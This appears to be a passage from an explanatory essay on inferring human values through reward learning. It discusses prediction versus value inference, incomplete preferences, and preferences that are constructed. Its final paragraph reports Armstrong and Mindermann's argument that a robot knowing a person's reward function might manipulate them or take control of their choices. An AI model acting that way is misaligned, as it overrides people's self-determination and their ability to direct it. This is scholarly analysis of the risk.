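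Predicting behaviour and inferring values are less closely linked than this argument suggests. Shah and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted a person's moves in new grids with the same rewards but different walls. For people who planned perfectly, the exact calculation predicted only 26% of moves, perhaps because several moves are often equally good, yet the rewards it inferred were worth 98% of the maximum. The best predictor, at 72%, was a network that learned the planner and the rewards together without first imitating perfect planners, but the rewards it inferred were worth only 3% of the maximum. The network was not required to use its "rewards" as rewards, so they could help it predict behaviour without representing what the person wanted. Accurate predictions, even in changed situations, are therefore not enough to validate inferred values.

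### Whether a weight can represent a value

These methods all assume that a correct weight exists, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question. The weight *w* is an exchange rate between health and time, and a person may not have one. They give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option and still not regard them as equal. They cite experiments that found incomplete preferences of this kind.

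Such a gap is different from a tie. For someone with κ = 10 and *w* = 10/17, the two options at the door tie exactly when the threat is 0.7. If protection then takes 9 units of time instead of 10, they will choose it 98% of the time. Someone who can say only that their *w* is between 0.5 and 0.7 will remain undecided after the same change, because the options now tie at *w* = 0.56, which is still inside that range. If they then choose arbitrarily, an observer who uses the noisy choice rule will still report a single weight and conclude that they are careless.

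Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons. Those reasons involve concepts such as helpfulness. To judge whether an action was helpful, a robot has to work out what the other person was trying to do, not just measure some feature of the scene. Some concerns are also awkward to express as a sum of rewards over time. Someone may go into the building first because they promised a colleague they would, and a reward function can reflect this only if its description of the situation includes the promise.

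One reply is that the person at the door has to do something, and whatever they do implies some trade-off between health and time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept part of this. They describe utility functions as compact and useful approximations, and think reward learning suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value off against another. Searching a building while weighing two known drawbacks is probably such a task, unlike acting as someone's general assistant.

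Another reply is to make the model richer. The observer could infer an interval for *w*, or keep health and time as separate rewards that the person combines only sometimes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model in which people evaluate the options by each of their values, combine the results where they can, and then decide. Their model still gives a likelihood, so Bayes' rule still applies. But it makes values and flaws harder to separate, because a person can go wrong at any of the three stages and the observer sees only the decision. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that decisions alone may reveal too little about people's concepts, and suggest getting some of that information from language models, which have learned from human writing how people use evaluative words.

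Richer models don't help if the values change while the observer is learning them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct preferences partly through their interactions with AI systems, so a system that satisfies people's preferences may have done so by changing what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann describe manipulation differently, as putting a person in a situation where they act badly by the standard of their own reward function. A robot that knew the reward function could recognise manipulation but might still manipulate the person, because if the person is less than fully rational, a robot can better maximise their true reward function by taking control of their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their framework does not yet capture self-determination.
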